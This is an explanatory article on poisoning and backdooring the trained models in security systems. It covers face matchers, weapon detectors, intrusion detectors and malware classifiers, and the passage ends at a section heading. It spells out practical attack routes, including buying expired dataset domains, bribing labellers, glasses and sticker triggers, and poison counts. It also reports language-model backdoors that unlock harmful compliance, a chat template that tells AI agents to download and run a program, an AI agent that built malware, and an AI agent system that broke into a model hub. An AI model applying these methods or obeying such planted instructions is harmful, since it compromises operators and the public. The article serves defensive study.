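# Data poisoning of facial recognition and threat detection in security systems

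## How security systems use trained models, and what poisoning means

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. This is a concern in security because trained models now make many of the first decisions there, such as whether a traveller's face matches their passport photo, whether a passer-by is on a police watchlist, whether a suitcase contains a gun, or whether a file is malware. A poisoned model can make these decisions well in general and fail only in cases the attacker chose in advance. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations of such hidden failures in deep neural networks to 2017.

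Face recognition is the most visible of these systems, and its use is growing fast. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has checked a billion travellers by face, and uses the technology on entry at every US airport with international arrivals and on exit at 66 (McConvey, *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11*, 2026). In south London, more than 470,000 people walked past fixed police cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). The pilot led to 173 arrests, and the government has since put £11 million into tripling the number of camera vans for live face recognition in England and Wales (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). Shops are adopting the technology too. The supermarket chain Sainsbury's had it in just over 55 stores in July 2026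 and planned to reach up to 200 by the end of the year (SC Media, *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting*, 2026).

### From a camera image to a match

*SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a survey and measurement of attacks on complete face recognition systems, describes the usual sequence of steps. First, a neural network called a face detector searches the image for faces and outputs a box around each one, plus the positions of a few landmarks. The detectors in the paper's experiments give five landmarks, at the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. An alignment step then rotates and scales the cropped face until the eyes sit at fixed points, a third of the way down the picture and 30% and 70% of the way across. Alignment is a geometric calculation that involves no training, but it depends entirely on the landmarks, so wrong landmarks produce a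 crooked face.

Next comes antispoofing, the check that the camera sees a live face and not a photo, a screen or a mask. A second network gives the face a liveness score, and the system rejects faces that score too low. A third network, the feature extractor, turns each remaining face into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 of them in these experiments) that the system can compare with other such lists. The matcher then measures the distance between the new embedding e₁ and a stored one e₂, and reports a match if

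d(e₁, e₂) ≤ δ

where δ is a threshold that somebody has to set. The stored embeddings come from enrolment, the step at which the operator records a person's reference face. Together they form the gallery, and a watchlist is a gallery of wanted people.

The extractor is trained on many photos of many people but does not store a list of their names. Training moves the embeddings of one person's photos close together and keeps those of different people at least some margin apart. If that goes well, the same spacing holds for people who were not in the training set, so an airport can enrol a new employee by storing one embedding, without retraining. This generalization also means that a corrupted extractor can fail on people the attacker knew nothing about when preparing the poisoned data.

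Each of the three networks also has its own training data, often from a different supplier. Le Roux and colleagues found that corrupting any one network can compromise the whole system.

### One face against one, or one against many

A door lock or a passport gate performs verification. The person claims an identity by presenting a card or a passport, and the system compares their face only with the image for that identity (one-to-one). A street camera with a watchlist performs identification, which means it compares each face with everyone in the gallery without anyone claiming an identity (one-to-many). Police officers also use identification when they photograph someone on the spot to find out who they are. According to the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2026), 100 officers in London were trialling this in November 2026.

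Both kinds of system make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person. The false rejection rate is the share of comparisons between a person and their own reference face that it wrongly rejects. Lowering the threshold δ reduces false matches but increases false rejections.

Who is harmed by an error depends on how the system is used. At a passport gate, a false match lets an impostor through on someone else's document, while a false rejection sends an honest traveller to the staffed desk, a minor inconvenience. On a watchlist system, a false rejection lets a wanted person pass undetected, while a false match means police may stop an innocent passer-by or shop staff may throw them out. SC Media mentions a shopper whom a supermarket wrongly ejected after an alert.

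Identification also raises the chance of a false match. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, an impostor who tries one stolen passport at a gate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through. A street camera using the same model and threshold with a watchlist of 10,000 people compares every passer-by with all 10,000. If those comparisons were independent (in practice they are not quite), the chance of at least one false match per passer-by would be 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. A watchlist system therefore needs a much stricter threshold, which makes it miss more of the people on the list.

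London's figures suggest how strict the matching is. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras falsely flagged ten people, eight of them black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Big Brother Watch (2025) put the number of people scanned over about the same year at more than 3 million, or roughly one false alert for every 300,000 faces. The number of wanted people the cameras failed to recognise is much harder to find because a miss leaves no record, which would also help an attacker who could cause one.

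### Detectors for objects, network traffic and files

An object detector takes an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" or "knife" and a score for how strongly the model supports that label. The operator picks a cut-off score, and the system drops everything below it. CBP runs at least 350 towers with such detectors, mostly along the Mexican border. When a tower's radar picks up movement, its cameras zoom in, and a model that recognises people, animals and vehicles alerts the agents, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The global net* (Anna, 2026).

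Baggage scanners can use the same kind of model on X-ray images. It again outputs boxes, labels and scores, but the images are harder to read because X-rays pass through everything in the bag and the outlines of its contents overlap. A screener looks at the marked regions and decides whether to open the bag. An object detector can fail by drawing no box around an object, giving a box the wrong label, or drawing a box around nothing. Le Roux and colleagues note that researchers have used backdoors to cause all three failures.

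An intrusion detector typically reduces each network connection to a row of measurements, such as its duration and the number of bytes sent in each direction, and outputs a label or a score for "normal" or "attack". A malware classifier does much the same with a file, using properties such as its size, its structure and the system functions it calls. Criminals keep changing their software, so operators have to retrain these classifiers on new samples, some of which the criminals wrote.

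### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses the term "data poisoning" only for attacks in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It calls an attack "model poisoning" when the adversary directly controls the model's parameters. Secretly adding a face to the gallery after training fits neither definition, although the result at the door may look the same.

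A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. The trigger is the pattern or object that activates it, such as a pair of glasses, a sticker or a faint ripple across the whole image. To plant a backdoor through data alone, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the training examples and ensures that those examples carry the label the attacker wants, called the target label. In poison-label poisoning, the attacker changes the labels, for example by labelling a photo of Anna wearing the glasses as "Boris". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves every label correct and adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with that label.

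No step of this requires the attacker to touch the training program. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make a total error, the loss, as small as possible, and Guo and colleagues write the loss of a poisoned training run as a sum of two parts:

total loss = loss on the unaltered examples + loss on the altered examples

The program treats both parts alike. A large network has enough capacity to make both small at once by learning the ordinary task and the rule that the trigger overrides everything else.

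Two numbers describe such an attack. The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, so 500 altered photos in a set of 10,000 make a poison rate of 5%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wants. If 970 out of 1,000 test images with the trigger produce that output, the rate is 97%. For a classifier, Guo and colleagues exclude images that truly belong to the attacker's target class, since a clean model would give them that label anyway. For a face-matching model, Le Roux and colleagues take pairs of different people who both wear the trigger and measure how often the system accepts them as the same person.

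### Evasion and injected video

Evasion means fooling an uncorrupted model by altering only the input it receives in use. It is easy to confuse with a backdoor attack because both can use the same props and look the same to a guard watching the attackers. In a well-known case of altered input mentioned by NIST, glasses caused a system to misidentify the people wearing them. Le Roux and colleagues use glasses as a backdoor trigger.

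An evasion attacker has to find a weakness the model already has, usually by computing a special pattern against that model or a similar one. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness beforehand and can choose a trigger that is cheap and inconspicuous. However, NIST observes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the research literature that require control of both the training data and the input in use. Replacing the corrupted model with a clean one removes the backdoor but does not prevent evasion, which works on clean models.

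An attacker can also inject false input into a camera feed by replacing the video between the lens and the model, for instance with a recording or a computer-generated face. This differs from poisoning because the model and its training data remain intact. Nobody needs to stand in front of the camera. The attack exploits the connection between the camera and the model, which the operator can protect by authenticating the camera and the signal. NIST leaves attacks on the platform around a model to ordinary cybersecurity.

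### What the attacker wants

Some attackers may only want the system to work badly. NIST classes such general degradation as an attack on availability. Staff soon ignore or switch off a face recognition system that raises false alarms all day. But a model that performs worse overall also scores worse in testing, so the owner has a fair chance of noticing before installation.

The other aims are narrower, and NIST classes them as integrity violations. In a chosen miss, the system passes a particular wanted person, weapon or malicious file as harmless. This is the natural goal against a watchlist, baggage scanner or malware classifier, where the attacker gains by not setting off an alarm. In a chosen false match, the system accepts one person as another. An intruder needs this at a door or passport gate, but on a watchlist it could also get an innocent person stopped.

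Neither aim requires a trigger. NIST distinguishes backdoor poisoning, which uses one, from targeted poisoning, which makes a model fail on a few specific, unmodified inputs. A trigger is more flexible, since the attacker can give it to someone else or choose when to carry it.

### Why ordinary tests do not reveal a backdoor

A clean model and a backdoored model that detect weapons in bags can have the same test accuracy. For example, a tester might run both on 10,000 X-ray images and find that each gets 9,900 right, an accuracy of 99%. The backdoored model also misses the weapon in 97% of images where the bag carries a certain metal tag, the trigger. None of the 10,000 test images shows that tag, so these misses don't affect the measured accuracy.

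A larger test set does not help. If q is the share of test images that contain the trigger, then

measured accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy without the trigger + q × accuracy with it

and when q is zero the last term vanishes, whether the tester has ten thousand images or ten million. The larger set does shrink the margin of error around the 99%, from about 0.2 percentage points to less than 0.01. The tester ends up with a superbly precise figure for bags without the tag. Even if the tag turned up by accident in one image in a million, ten million images would contain about ten of them, and the ten or so extra misses would disappear among 100,000 ordinary errors.

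Real backdoored models behave like the invented one. Guo and colleagues list near-equal accuracy on clean test data as a requirement for an effective backdoor attack, and attackers have little trouble meeting it. Le Roux and colleagues trained eight backdoored versions of one face detector, and all eight scored slightly higher on ordinary images than the clean version, with average precision of 97.9% to 98.7% compared with 97.8%.

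## How corrupted data and models reach a security system

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor, so a buyer's safety depends heavily on whether an attacker can plant one. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note that a vast literature assumes the attacker can alter the training set and then studies the consequences. They asked instead whether an outsider could get altered images into real datasets, and found that $60 would be enough.

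### Images collected from the web

Many large image datasets are lists of links. For each image, the maintainer publishes a web address and a label or caption, and users download the image from the original site. This spares the maintainer the cost of storing hundreds of terabytes and the legal trouble of republishing other people's pictures, but it also means the dataset can change after its release. Domain names are leased, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and put a new picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because later users download a different image from the one the maintainer saw.

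The attacker controls the images on the purchased domain but not their labels, which are fixed in the published list. Fixed labels give a face dataset little protection. Each label is a person's name, so someone who buys a domain that used to host photos of an actor can replace them with photos of other people wearing a certain pair of glasses. A model that uses the dataset is then trained on wrongly labelled faces. The attacker could also keep every label correct by serving real photos of the actor with the glasses added.

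To measure the exposure, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. Three of the ten datasets consist of faces, mostly of celebrities:

| Face dataset | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32%, or about 190 images | at least 15 |
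| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61%, or about 610 images | at least 7 |
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17%, or about 4,400 images | at least 3 |

Older lists have a larger share of expired domains, but the newer ones are so large that even a tiny share amounts to many images. In LAION-400M, a 2021 set of about 400 million captioned images, 0.71% of the data was on expired domains. Controlling 0.01% of the set, about 40,000 images, cost less than $60 a year at 2023 prices. COYO-700M, a similar dataset, was vulnerable on the day of its release because compiling it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had expired by then.

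To get the download figures, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset. Their server logged who sent each request and returned an error. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, choosing captions whose images were on domains for sale for a total of $1,000, and trained a model that matches images with text. In 60% of cases, the model gave a particular picture the wrong label they had chosen for it, without a trigger. The 60% comes from one model that does not match faces, so it is weak evidence of how often an attack on a passport gate would succeed. But the result makes it hard to argue that a few bad images have no effect in a large dataset.

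Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, by searching two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found none in LAION-400M and one in the other dataset, where a domain speculator's site returned an advert for every image request. They did not run this search on the face datasets.

Some attackers need to control a page for only minutes. Many training sets use the complete copies of Wikipedia that it publishes twice a month. If an article is vandalized when the copying program reaches it, the vandalism stays in the copy even if an editor soon removes it from the site. The program visits articles in a predictable order, so attackers can time their edits. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could get into the copies of 6.5% of English articles, although account bans and limits on editing would probably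 stop an attacker long before that.

The remedy for split-view poisoning is to check each downloaded file against a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the original file's contents that no longer matches if anyone alters them. By May 2024, six of the ten datasets published hashes of their images, and img2dataset, the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests, had an option to check them. None of the six is a face dataset. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes before the study, but most of the popular download scripts ignore them, and VGG Face has none. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, also lacked hashes.

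Strict checking also shrinks the dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Site owners had presumably resized or recompressed most of the others, but a hash check rejects them along with any poisoned images. A developer who would lose that much data will be tempted to switch the check off. The buyer of the finished camera system can't check anything and may not know which datasets the supplier used.

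### Shared datasets and hired labellers

An attacker who publishes a whole dataset controls both the images and the labels, so they can choose any kind of poisoning and any poison rate. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen to a network intrusion detector. The attacker could upload a poisoned dataset to a popular site such as Kaggle or Zenodo, or set up a site that imitates the source of a genuine dataset and offers an altered copy. This takes little more than a free account and a dataset that people want. Labelled records of real attacks are so scarce that, according to Høyheim and colleagues, even military developers may have to rely on open data.

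Purchased data can also be poisoned. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists commercial data vendors as a point of entry, alongside web scraping and open datasets. The buyer at least has a contract and a vendor to question. A matching hash from the vendor proves that the files did not change in transit, but not that they were free of corruption when the vendor computed it.

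Another company often does the labelling, and an attacker could infiltrate or bribe it. A labeller normally can't alter the images, but may not need to. "Label Poisoning Is All You Need" describes a method called FLIP that plants a backdoor by changing only the labels.

The client can ask a second team to relabel a random sample, which works better against carelessness than against sabotage. Suppose a bribed labeller has altered 500 labels out of 100,000, and honest labellers get 2% wrong. A check of 1,000 images would find about 20 honest mistakes and 5 altered labels. The five would look like honest mistakes unless the images had something in common, such as the same pair of glasses. If the attacker used clean-label poisoning, the poisoned images would have correct labels, so relabelling would not reveal them.

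### A fixed share or a fixed number

The risk from these routes depends on how many examples an attacker needs. If an attack requires a fixed share p of a training set with N examples, the attacker has to supply p × N of them. At 0.1%, that means 1,000 images in a set of one million and 100,000 in a set of 100 million, so a larger dataset is harder to poison. If the attack requires a fixed number k, the necessary share is k / N, which shrinks as the dataset grows, so adding clean data gives no protection. It may even help the attacker, since each additional source is another place to insert the k examples.

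Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to corrupt language models of different sizes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

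Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller and more specific dataset. Here the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate, which depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

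None of these were vision models, and whether a face matcher or a weapon detector behaves the same way is an open question. An experiment to answer it would have to vary the size of the dataset, because with only 10,000 images, for example, a 1% poison rate and a fixed count of 100 poisoned images are the same thing. The backdoors were also simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether those planted in the initial training survive the later stages that turn a language model into a product.

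Anthropic argues in its own summary of the study that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen material into a particular developer's training set, rather than the number of examples. This seems right for a security vendor that collects its own images, but much less so for one that downloads images from a public list of links.

### Models that somebody else has trained

A company that trains models for a client has more power than any of the attackers above, because it chooses the data, the labels and the training program. It can poison as much of the data as it likes, since the client never sees it, or edit the model's weights directly. The client can measure the model's accuracy but can't detect a trigger that way. It could demand the data and repeat the training, but that would remove most of the benefit of outsourcing. The main restraint on the company is that the client knows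 its name and can sue.

A downloaded model carries the same technical risk, but the downloader has no contract with its maker. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, had 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026, and anyone can add one. The downloader gets the file, a description, and perhaps some test scores.

That file can contain malicious code or a learned backdoor. Malicious code is an ordinary computer program that runs when someone loads or uses the model. Some common file formats allow this because they store instructions for rebuilding the model as well as its parameters. Such code can steal passwords or open a connection to the attacker's server, even if the model itself is useless. A learned backdoor exists only in the parameters, so the file loads normally and the computer does nothing unusual, but the model matches the wrong face.

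Malicious code on public hubs is well documented. For *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) loaded and ran 105,000 models that people had uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026, and recorded what each one did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models, two of which they class as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine, and users had downloaded it 108 times in the three days before the scan detected it. Its description listed a language model of about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10 kilobytes, so checking the size would have exposed it. By August, Ali and Case had found another 105 malicious models.

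Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million Hugging Face repositories in November 2026 for malicious files in GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer. Five repositories were malicious and had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two of them had a Windows remote-control program attached after the end of the model data, which the loading software does not read. The other three abused the chat template, a small script that formats a conversation before it is passed to the model. When a certain phrase appeared, the script inserted a hidden instruction for an AI agent to download and run a program.

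This last trick has a trigger and looks much like a backdoor from outside, but its rule is in a readable script next to the parameters rather than learned by the model, so a tool can find and remove it. Taking a file off one site can still leave copies elsewhere. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but a copy of one file was still available on another site, Ollama.

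Malicious model files no longer take much human effort to produce. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case that the security company JFrog found. An AI agent published a password stealer disguised as a small language model. The program ran first on the agent's own machine and leaked the agent's credentials. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

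An attacker who broke into a hub could also replace models that people already trust. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported access to some internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

The scans in these cases could not have found a learned backdoor, though none of the malicious models had one. Ali and Case watched for suspicious actions such as reading password files, and Düzgün inspected the parts of the file around the parameters. Checking the parameters themselves is much harder. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), researchers planted backdoors in language models by changing a small part of their parameters, then tried a scanner on 5 backdoored and 17 clean files. It labelled four of the backdoored files as backdoored and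 the other 18 files, including all the clean ones, as suspicious, so a buyer could not have used it to confirm that any file was clean.

### Fine-tuning and retraining on the system's own logs

Developers usually download a model and fine-tune it on their own images, so an attacker can corrupt either the starting model or the new images. Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken an inherited backdoor but does not reliably remove it. When Souly and colleagues continued training backdoored models on clean text, the attack success rate fell slowly, and by different amounts depending on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

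Developers also share the results of fine-tuning as adapters, small files that modify a larger model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, warn that adapters for language models can carry backdoors too. A developer may vet the large model carefully and then add a stranger's adapter to it.

Attackers with no access to the developer can poison a system that is retrained on logs. When the operator of an intrusion detector collects and labels recent records for retraining, an attacker can contribute to them just by sending traffic. Høyheim and colleagues note that examples containing a trigger may then be labelled as benign. If the operator treats everything that raised no alarm as normal, the attacker doesn't need to bribe anyone. Malware classifiers have a similar weakness when their labels come from antivirus products.

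The attacker can influence only what an outsider can change. In their experiments, Høyheim and colleagues altered only properties that a sender can set in network packets, such as the time-to-live value, which limits how many machines may forward a packet. Here the operator owns all the data and can inspect it, although the researchers' dataset alone has more than 1.9 million records. Face recognition is less exposed, because enrolling or scanning a person does not retrain the extractor. Walking past a camera in odd glasses does not affect the model unless the vendor later trains on the footage.

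### Private data or public parts

Expired domains and poisoned uploads pose little threat to a vendor that photographs its own volunteers and labels the pictures in-house. The realistic threats are an employee, a labelling company if the vendor outsources that work and, for intrusion and malware detectors, tampered logs. If the fixed-number result does carry over to vision, a labeller who handles a few hundred of the vendor's images might be able to poison its model. Many vendors with private data also start from a downloaded model, and they inherit its risks no matter how well they guard their own pictures.

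An integrator who assembles a system from public parts is much easier for an attacker to reach. The face detector, the antispoofing network and the extractor may come from three strangers, any one of whom could compromise the whole system. The attacker only needs to publish a model that people want to use. Malware authors have already published such files, and people downloaded them within days.

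An attacker can't choose who installs the model. Passwords stolen from almost any machine are useful, which is probably why the documented cases involve code. A backdoor in a face matcher is useful only if the attacker finds out which building uses it and goes there in person.

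## Backdoors in face-matching models

To use a backdoor in a face matcher, the attacker has to stand in front of its camera, so the trigger must be something a person can wear or hold. The first experiments, in 2017, used glasses as the trigger and worked well, but they tested a simpler type of model than most real systems use. Researchers first showed in 2025 that poisoned data alone can plant a backdoor in a modern face matcher.

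### How a model learns a trigger

Suppose an attacker adds photos of 50 different people to a training set, all wearing the same red glasses and all labelled "Boris". Learning that red glasses mean Boris is much easier for the network than memorising the 50 faces as exceptions. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps, each of which reduces the error on a few photos. Adjustments that depend on the glasses add up because the glasses look alike in every photo, while those that depend on the faces largely cancel out because the faces differ in shape, skin and pose. The clean photos in the training set keep the model accurate on people who don't wear the glasses.

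When Le Roux and colleagues trained face extractors from scratch, faces with the trigger typically began to match each other before different photos of the same real person did. Their defence, Early Identity Pruning, relies on this difference in timing.

Researchers usually insert the trigger by editing photos, which is quicker than photographing people in costume. Slightly rearranged, the formula that Le Roux and colleagues give for the edit is

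x′ = (1 − M) ⊗ x + M ⊗ (αT + (1 − α)x)

Here x is the original photo, T is a picture of the trigger and x′ is the altered photo. The mask M is 1 for each pixel that the trigger covers and 0 for every other pixel, and ⊗ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Pixels outside the trigger stay the same, and each pixel inside it becomes a mixture of trigger and photo, controlled by the transparency setting α. The trigger completely hides the face behind it at α = 1 and is invisible at α = 0. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the photo and 50 in the trigger, and α is 0.3, its new brightness is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 200 = 155.

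The formula can describe very different triggers. Le Roux and colleagues' smallest trigger is a square of random coloured dots in the corner of the face photo, with a mask that covers less than 2% of the pixels and α = 1. Another is a faint wave pattern over the whole face, with a mask that covers every pixel and α = 0.3. In poison-label poisoning, the attacker also replaces the photo's label y with the target label t, so the training example (x, y) becomes (x′, t).

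### The first experiments with glasses

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. Their model identified each face by choosing from a fixed list of those people. They edited purple sunglasses onto 57 photos, labeled them all with the same wrong name and added them to the training set. The trained model then gave that name to around 90% of the faces wearing the sunglasses. The added photos made up less than 0.01% of the training set, and accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.8% for a clean model. Other glasses never activated the backdoor, perhaps because the clean frames already included many people wearing glasses, labeled with their own names.

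Someone checking the training photos might notice 57 people in identical purple sunglasses, so Chen and colleagues tried making the glasses fainter in those photos (α = 0.2) and using full-strength ones to trigger the backdoor. With 57 photos, the sunglasses still worked more than 90% of the time. Even a large pair of black-framed reading glasses worked only about 7% of the time, and the frames needed about ten times as many altered photos to match the sunglasses. Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes.

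The researchers also tested real glasses on five friends. They photographed each friend from five angles in sunglasses and again in reading glasses. In each test, the training set contained photos of four friends and some altered photos, and the researchers tried the backdoor on the fifth friend. With 40 altered photos, the sunglasses worked in every photo of two of the friends. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200. The reading glasses were harder for the model to learn, but with 80 altered photos they worked from at least one angle for everyone, and an intruder at a door can often turn their head and try again. Five photos per person with each pair of glasses are too few to give a precise success rate.

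Chen and colleagues also carried out an attack without a trigger. They added five copies of one person's photo to the training data under somebody else's name, each with a little random noise. In ten repetitions with different photos, the model gave the wrong name to new noisy copies every time. This matters less in practice because a camera never takes exactly the same photo twice.

### Seven everyday objects

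Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, ran a larger test with real objects. Ten volunteers posed indoors and outdoors for 3,205 photos, 535 of them without a trigger and 2,670 with one of seven objects that anyone can buy. The researchers took three existing face recognition models and retrained the last two layers of each to name the ten volunteers. With a poison rate of 25%, the attack success rates were:

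| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

A clean model scores 10% on this measure, because one photo in ten shows the target person. Six of the objects worked well, although white tape was noticeably weaker on DenseNet. The earrings did badly and also reduced DenseNet's accuracy on ordinary photos to 63%, compared with 90% or more for every other object, so an owner would be unlikely to install that model. Increasing the poison rate to 40% raised the earrings' score to only 80% on VGG16, while its accuracy dropped to 75%.

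Wenger and colleagues traced the failure to the position of the earrings. Size was an unlikely cause, since the tattoos were about as small and worked. Maps of the image areas that most influenced the model's decision showed that it still relied on the middle of the face, even after training with the earrings. The researchers then edited the photos to move the objects. The earrings worked 99% of the time on the face and 69% off it, the bandana 98% and 72%, and the sunglasses 99% and 81%. Face models learn to ignore hair, collars and background, which change from day to day, and they treat a trigger at the edge of the picture in much the same way. Modern systems also crop the face before passing it to the extractor, which may cut the earrings out of the image.

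The experiment gave the attacker photos of everyone on the list, which is more than a real attacker would probably have. Wenger and colleagues therefore added their ten volunteers to 65 public figures from the PubFig dataset, let the attacker alter only the volunteers' photos, and made one of the public figures the target. Sunglasses still worked 100% of the time, the bandana and both tattoos at least 97%, the dots 85% and the tape 68%. The researchers also found that a model trained on photos with sunglasses or a bandana edited in responded to the real object about as often as to the edited one. The attacker can therefore prepare the poisoned data on a computer and needs the real object only for the attack itself.

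Wenger and colleagues' experiment, with a poison rate of 25%, used a similar number of altered photos to Chen and colleagues' experiment, with a rate of 0.01%. Wenger and colleagues trained on about 430 clean photos, so about 140 altered ones were enough to reach 25%. This fits the idea that an attack takes a fixed number of examples rather than a fixed share of the training data, as Souly and colleagues found with the language models they tested. But the comparison is weak evidence, because the two face experiments differed in their models, photos and glasses as well as in size.

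### Why a fixed list of names did not settle the matter

In both experiments, the model could only identify people in its training set. An attacker who wanted to pass as Boris needed a model with an output for Boris, and the owner would have had to retrain the model whenever a new employee arrived. A modern extractor is mostly used to compare the faces of people who were not in its training set. If the attacker ties the glasses to a stranger who happened to be in that set, it is unclear what this achieves at a door where the stranger has never enrolled.

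The training method gives the answer. During training, an extractor does have a list of names. Each of the κ people in the training set gets a direction in the 512-dimensional space of embeddings, and training turns the embedding of each photo towards the direction of the person on its label. In ArcFace, one of three versions of the method that Le Roux and colleagues used, the loss for a photo with label y is

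L = −log [ e^(s·cos(φ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(φ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos φ_j) ) ]

where φ_y is the angle between the photo's embedding and the direction of the labelled person, φ_j is the angle to the direction of another person j, and the sum runs over all the other people. The number s only sets the scale. The loss falls as the embedding gets closer to its own direction and further from the others. The margin m makes the task harder on purpose, because the loss treats the photo as if it were further from its own direction than it really is. Training therefore keeps pulling after the photo is already on the right side, and this leaves a gap between people.

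After training, the developer discards the κ directions and keeps only the extractor. Suppose the training set contained many different people with the trigger, all labelled t. The loss pulled their embeddings towards the direction of t, and the extractor still maps any face with the trigger to the same region after that direction is discarded. Two strangers who both wear the trigger therefore have similar embeddings, and the matcher accepts them as the same person.

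### From a changed training program to poisoned data alone

For several years it was unclear whether this would work in practice. In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) took attacks that succeed on fixed lists and measured how the resulting models compared people they had not seen in training. The attacks did poorly with both real and edited triggers. Each model had learned to tell apart only 5 to 100 people, and most had become bad at recognising anyone. For example, an ArcFace model trained on 100 people, with sunglasses as the trigger, rejected 59% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

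Voth and colleagues got around this by changing the training program as well as the data. Dane (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, a bachelor's thesis that introduced the method, describes a loss made of two parts:

total loss = loss for normal behaviour without the trigger + loss for the attacker's behaviour with it

A training set that mixes clean and altered photos produces a similar sum automatically, but here the attacker designs each part. One part can keep the embeddings of ordinary photos steady while the other moves the embeddings of photos with the trigger. Dane found the attack highly effective. The attacker must control the training program, so the attack suits a dishonest company that trains models for clients, but a bribed labeller or the buyer of an expired domain could not use it.

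Le Roux and colleagues then showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without changing the training program. They took clean extractors of five different designs and continued training them on a large face dataset in which 5% of the photos had a trigger and the wrong label. After this poison-label poisoning, extractors of all five designs matched different people 100% of the time, or nearly so, when both wore the trigger, on seven sets of test photos. The extractors also remained good at ordinary face matching. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, a clean version of one extractor (ResNet50) rejected 5.8% of genuine pairs, and a backdoored version rejected 5.4%.

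This seems to contradict Voth and colleagues, who found that poisoning the data was not enough. The most likely explanation is the size of the training task. An extractor trained on only 100 people learns little about telling strangers apart, so both its ordinary matching and its backdoor work less well. Le Roux and colleagues trained on thousands of people with a loss designed for comparing strangers, as a real vendor would. Their figures are for the extractor alone, tested on edited photos. In a complete system, many of these faces would fail at an earlier stage.

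### All-to-one backdoors and the insider

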